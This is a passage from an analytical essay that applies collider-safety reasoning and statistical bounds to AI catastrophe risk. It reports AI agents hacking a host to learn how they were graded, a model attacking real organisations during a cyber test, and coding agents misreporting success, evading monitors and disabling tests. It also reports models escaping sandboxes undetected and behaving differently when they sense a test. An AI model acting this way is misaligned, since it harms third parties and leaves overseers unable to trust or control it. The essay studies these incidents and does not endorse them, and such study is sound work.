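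Others reply that Pope demands too close a match, since hardly any historical precedent would count if its mechanism had to match in every detail. The RHIC panel made a similar complaint about critics who would not accept iron as a substitute for gold, but the panel was using its analogy to argue for safety rather than danger. Physicists could also test their substitute with RHIC's copper collisions, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with gradient training in place of natural selection.

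The differences Pope identifies seem to weaken the case for a sudden leap in ability more than the case for unintended goals. For unintended goals, Yudkowsky and Soares need only the premise that training acts on performance without directly setting the goal, which is true of both evolution and gradient training. Gradient training keeps changes that improve the score, whatever tendencies they create. But nobody supervised evolution or intended it to produce a particular goal. Developers can choose the examples, test the model and retrain it, so they might get unintended goals less often, or less extreme ones.

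### What humans did to other species

A related argument is based on how human intelligence affected other species. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. People drove other species extinct by clearing land, hunting for food and carrying rats to islands, but rarely set out to exterminate them. New Zealand's moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival. An AI might likewise harm us without hostility if its goals left no room for ours.

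Other species have fared differently. Several kinds of whale have partly recovered since countries restricted commercial whaling, and dogs and chickens are far more numerous than they would be without people, though many chickens live in poor conditions. These outcomes amount to one trial rather than thousands, because they all have the same cause, which is that one species became much more capable than the rest. The fates of other animals are therefore evidence about humans more than about intelligent beings in general. There is also an observer selection effect, because only the species that came out on top could be discussing the question.

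The resemblance to AI is disputed here too. Gorillas had no part in designing humans, but developers build AI systems, choose how to train them and can switch them off. The comparison seems apt only to people who expect that control to fail, and they need another argument to show that it will.

### What a single case can support

The collider arguments relied on a great many trials in which no catastrophe occurred. Human evolution is only one trial, but it produced the feared mismatch between what a process rewards and what the resulting mind wants. That one case is enough to refute the claim that a process which rewards only one result must produce a mind that wants it.

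Human evolution is much weaker evidence of how often a mismatch occurs. If the chance were below 5%, a single trial would produce a mismatch less than one time in twenty. One mismatch in one trial therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the chance is between 5% and 100%. Even that lower limit holds only if evolution is a fair test of AI training.

Doubt about how closely human evolution resembles AI training weakens the evidence further. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: that training produces unintended goals nine times in ten, and that it does so one time in ten. If human evolution is a fair test, its outcome should raise their confidence in the first view from 50% to 90%. If they think there is only an even chance that it is a fair test, and that otherwise the outcome was a coin toss, their confidence should rise to 70%. Better arguments about the resemblance could move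 that figure anywhere between 50% and 90%, but raising it above 90% would take more trials.

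## AI systems already in use as a test of later ones

Human evolution is a single trial of a different process. AI systems already in use provide many more trials. More than a billion people use these systems, and no global catastrophe has followed. Although these trials are man-made, they have to meet the same conditions as natural experiments. In particular, a clean record limits the danger from later systems only if those systems resemble the earlier ones.

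### The argument from gradual deployment

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks. On this view, years of ordinary use provide growing evidence of safety, because a system with dangerous tendencies would usually have shown them in some smaller way.

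One objection is that a system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI makes deception easier to detect.

During an evaluation in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) count this in favour of their "continuity hypothesis", because people noticed the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

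They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The first admission weakens their argument, which depends on people being careful at each stage. They report that many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, which would make such incidents more common and more damaging.

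### Strangelets or black holes

The same dispute arose over colliders. Before RHIC started, the AGS and the NA50 experiment had already collided heavy nuclei at lower energies without harm. Those collisions could not show that RHIC was safe if the danger began only at higher energies. But physicists had reason to think it didn't, at least for strangelets, which should form more readily at lower energies.

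By contrast, if gravity becomes strong only at 5 TeV, collisions at RHIC's 0.2 TeV can't make a black hole, however many there are. RHIC's 25 years of safe running would then be no evidence about black holes at the LHC.

Narayanan and Kapoor in effect treat the danger from AI like the danger from strangelets, which weaker colliders would have revealed. Their opponents think it may be more like the danger from black holes. A chatbot that cannot carry out a long plan could not seize control of anything, whatever its goals were, so its harmlessness does not bound the risk from a system that can carry one out.

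An AI's behaviour, unlike a particle's, might also depend on its chance of success. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether three models made by the company Anthropic would sabotage safety research, and found no instances. The institute cautioned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

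Nobody knows what level of ability would be dangerous, and even measuring ability is getting harder. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though the results suggested its abilities were roughly on trend. In November METR judged a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above another recent Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results.

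The danger from AI may not grow steadily even if its abilities do. Similarly, in some models, the LHC's latest small increase in energy makes the heaviest black holes far more common.

Later systems may also differ in how developers train them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes UK AISI's finding that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "not just raw capability". A change in training could therefore make a later model safer than its predecessors despite greater capability, or more dangerous without any gain in capability.

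Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### What a clean record would bound

Suppose, to use an invented number, that AI agents have completed N = 10 billion tasks without a catastrophe. By the formula for null results, the chance that one task causes a catastrophe is below 3/N, or 3 in 10 billion, at 95% confidence. If later systems are similar and carry out n tasks, the bound on their total risk is

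1 − e^(−3n/N),

which is close to 3n/N when n is much smaller than N.

| Tasks carried out by later systems | Bound if they are similar | Bound if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.03% | None |
| 100 million | 3% | None |
| 10 billion | 95% | None |

The last column is empty because none of the ten billion tasks was a fair test of a dissimilar system, and it would still be empty with a hundred times as many tasks.

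Growth in AI use weakens even the reassurance in the middle column. If use doubles every year, next year will bring as many tasks as all previous years combined, which is the case in the bottom row. The record would then rule out only a risk above 95%. The collider argument did not have this problem, because cosmic rays had already caused far more collisions than the LHC would.

Counting tasks also assumes that they are independent. If the danger comes from a goal that a model acquired in training, every copy of the model has that goal, and a billion conversations with it may count as only one trial. The relevant N would then be the number of different models. If fifty models had caused no catastrophe, the bound on the risk from the fifty-first would be about 6%, even if it were similar to the others.

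### Whether tests resemble real use

Developers test models before release, so they don't have to wait for a record of ordinary use. These tests can include temptations that users would rarely present. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. It also reports that newer models behaved better, which seems encouraging.

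However, an AI model, unlike a gold nucleus, might behave differently when it is being studied. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure given in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026).

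A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test helped shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

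Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models behave better in tests, according to XenoSpectrum. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from better training, but it might not if the models have become better at recognising tests.

We can treat this like the black holes that fly through the Earth without stopping, where only a fraction f of the trials counted. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. If all of them resemble real use, the bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If we count only the 4% in which the model never considers being in a test, 40 trials remain and the bound rises to 7.5%. This count is pessimistic, because a model might suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. But it could come to include too many tests, since Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have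 recognised a test.

### What observed failures add

Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour, because a model that suspects a test has little reason to look worse than it is. However, it might still misbehave because it believes nobody will be hurt. In a 2026 hacking exercise, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

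Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A model's belief that everything is simulated is therefore a poor excuse, since the model can be wrong and do real damage. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model thought its victims were simulated.

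The rate of such failures depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed its models could have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. It found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth case that this search had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as severe, so the rate across the wider set is four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million.

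The second figure is misleading as a measure of safety. An automated first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of those transcripts, so most of the others probably gave the model no chance to fail in this way. Including them is like counting cosmic rays too weak to match the collider. In UK AISI's exercise, which always gave the model that chance, the rate was about one in five.

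*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some added code to a project's main version without permission. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway.

Physicists had no data like this, because nobody has ever seen a strangelet. The failures refute any claim that present training makes models reliably stay within their instructions. But we cannot infer the likelihood of a catastrophe from them, because an AI would also have to gain enough power to do worldwide harm, and people would have to fail to stop it. A 2% rate of misbehaviour is compatible with a large or a tiny risk of catastrophe, depending on how likely those later steps are. Similarly, the Castle Bravo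 test showed that bomb designers could be badly wrong, but it did not make ignition of the atmosphere much more likely.

The failures have nonetheless changed at least one official estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

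Kapoor and Narayanan find the same incidents partly reassuring because people noticed them early, but this is reassuring only while detection keeps up with what models can do. UK AISI tested this with simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to limit what a model can reach. In the least protected one, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. It still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

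*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these tests, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In a separate personal comment, Taylor wrote that people can usually catch current systems that deliberately misbehave, but that we might be playing on "easy-mode today". If he is right, failures might worsen gradually, as the continuity hypothesis predicts, while people see a smaller share of them.

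### The "Compton constant"

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had worked with Nick Bostrom on a bound for vacuum decay, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", which he proposed with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper report on the proposal, defines the constant as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's remark about the odds that the first atomic bomb would destroy the world.

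Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he puts the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%. He also wants several companies to agree on a standard method, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety measures.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published the month before, rejects probabilities of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, such as the accident data that car insurers use, or a precise model, as in poker. They find neither for AI catastrophe. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

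Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish chance from ignorance, as Calogero did for strangelets. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, and the 2% reflected astronomers' uncertainty about it, which further measurements resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is a risk of this type, since research might show that the true risk is zero. If so, a Compton constant calculated today would mostly measure researchers' ignorance.

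A simple calculation shows how much such a number would depend on judgement. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that later systems will resemble present ones, and a 10% risk of losing control if they do not. However long and clean the record of present systems becomes, the total risk cannot fall below

0.5 × 10% = 5%.

Someone who puts the second figure at 0.1% gets a minimum of 0.05%, a hundred times lower. The record of present systems can't be used to choose between the two estimates, because by assumption it applies only if later systems are similar. The physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere could at least compare energy gains with losses, but AI researchers have no agreed equation for a similar comparison.

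Anthropic's "low" avoids numbers but still depends on a judgement about how far its earlier models resemble its next ones. It is also harder to check than a number, because readers cannot tell how low it is. I would not rely on the value of a published Compton constant, but the assumptions behind it could be useful, because outsiders could check them as Kent did for RHIC.
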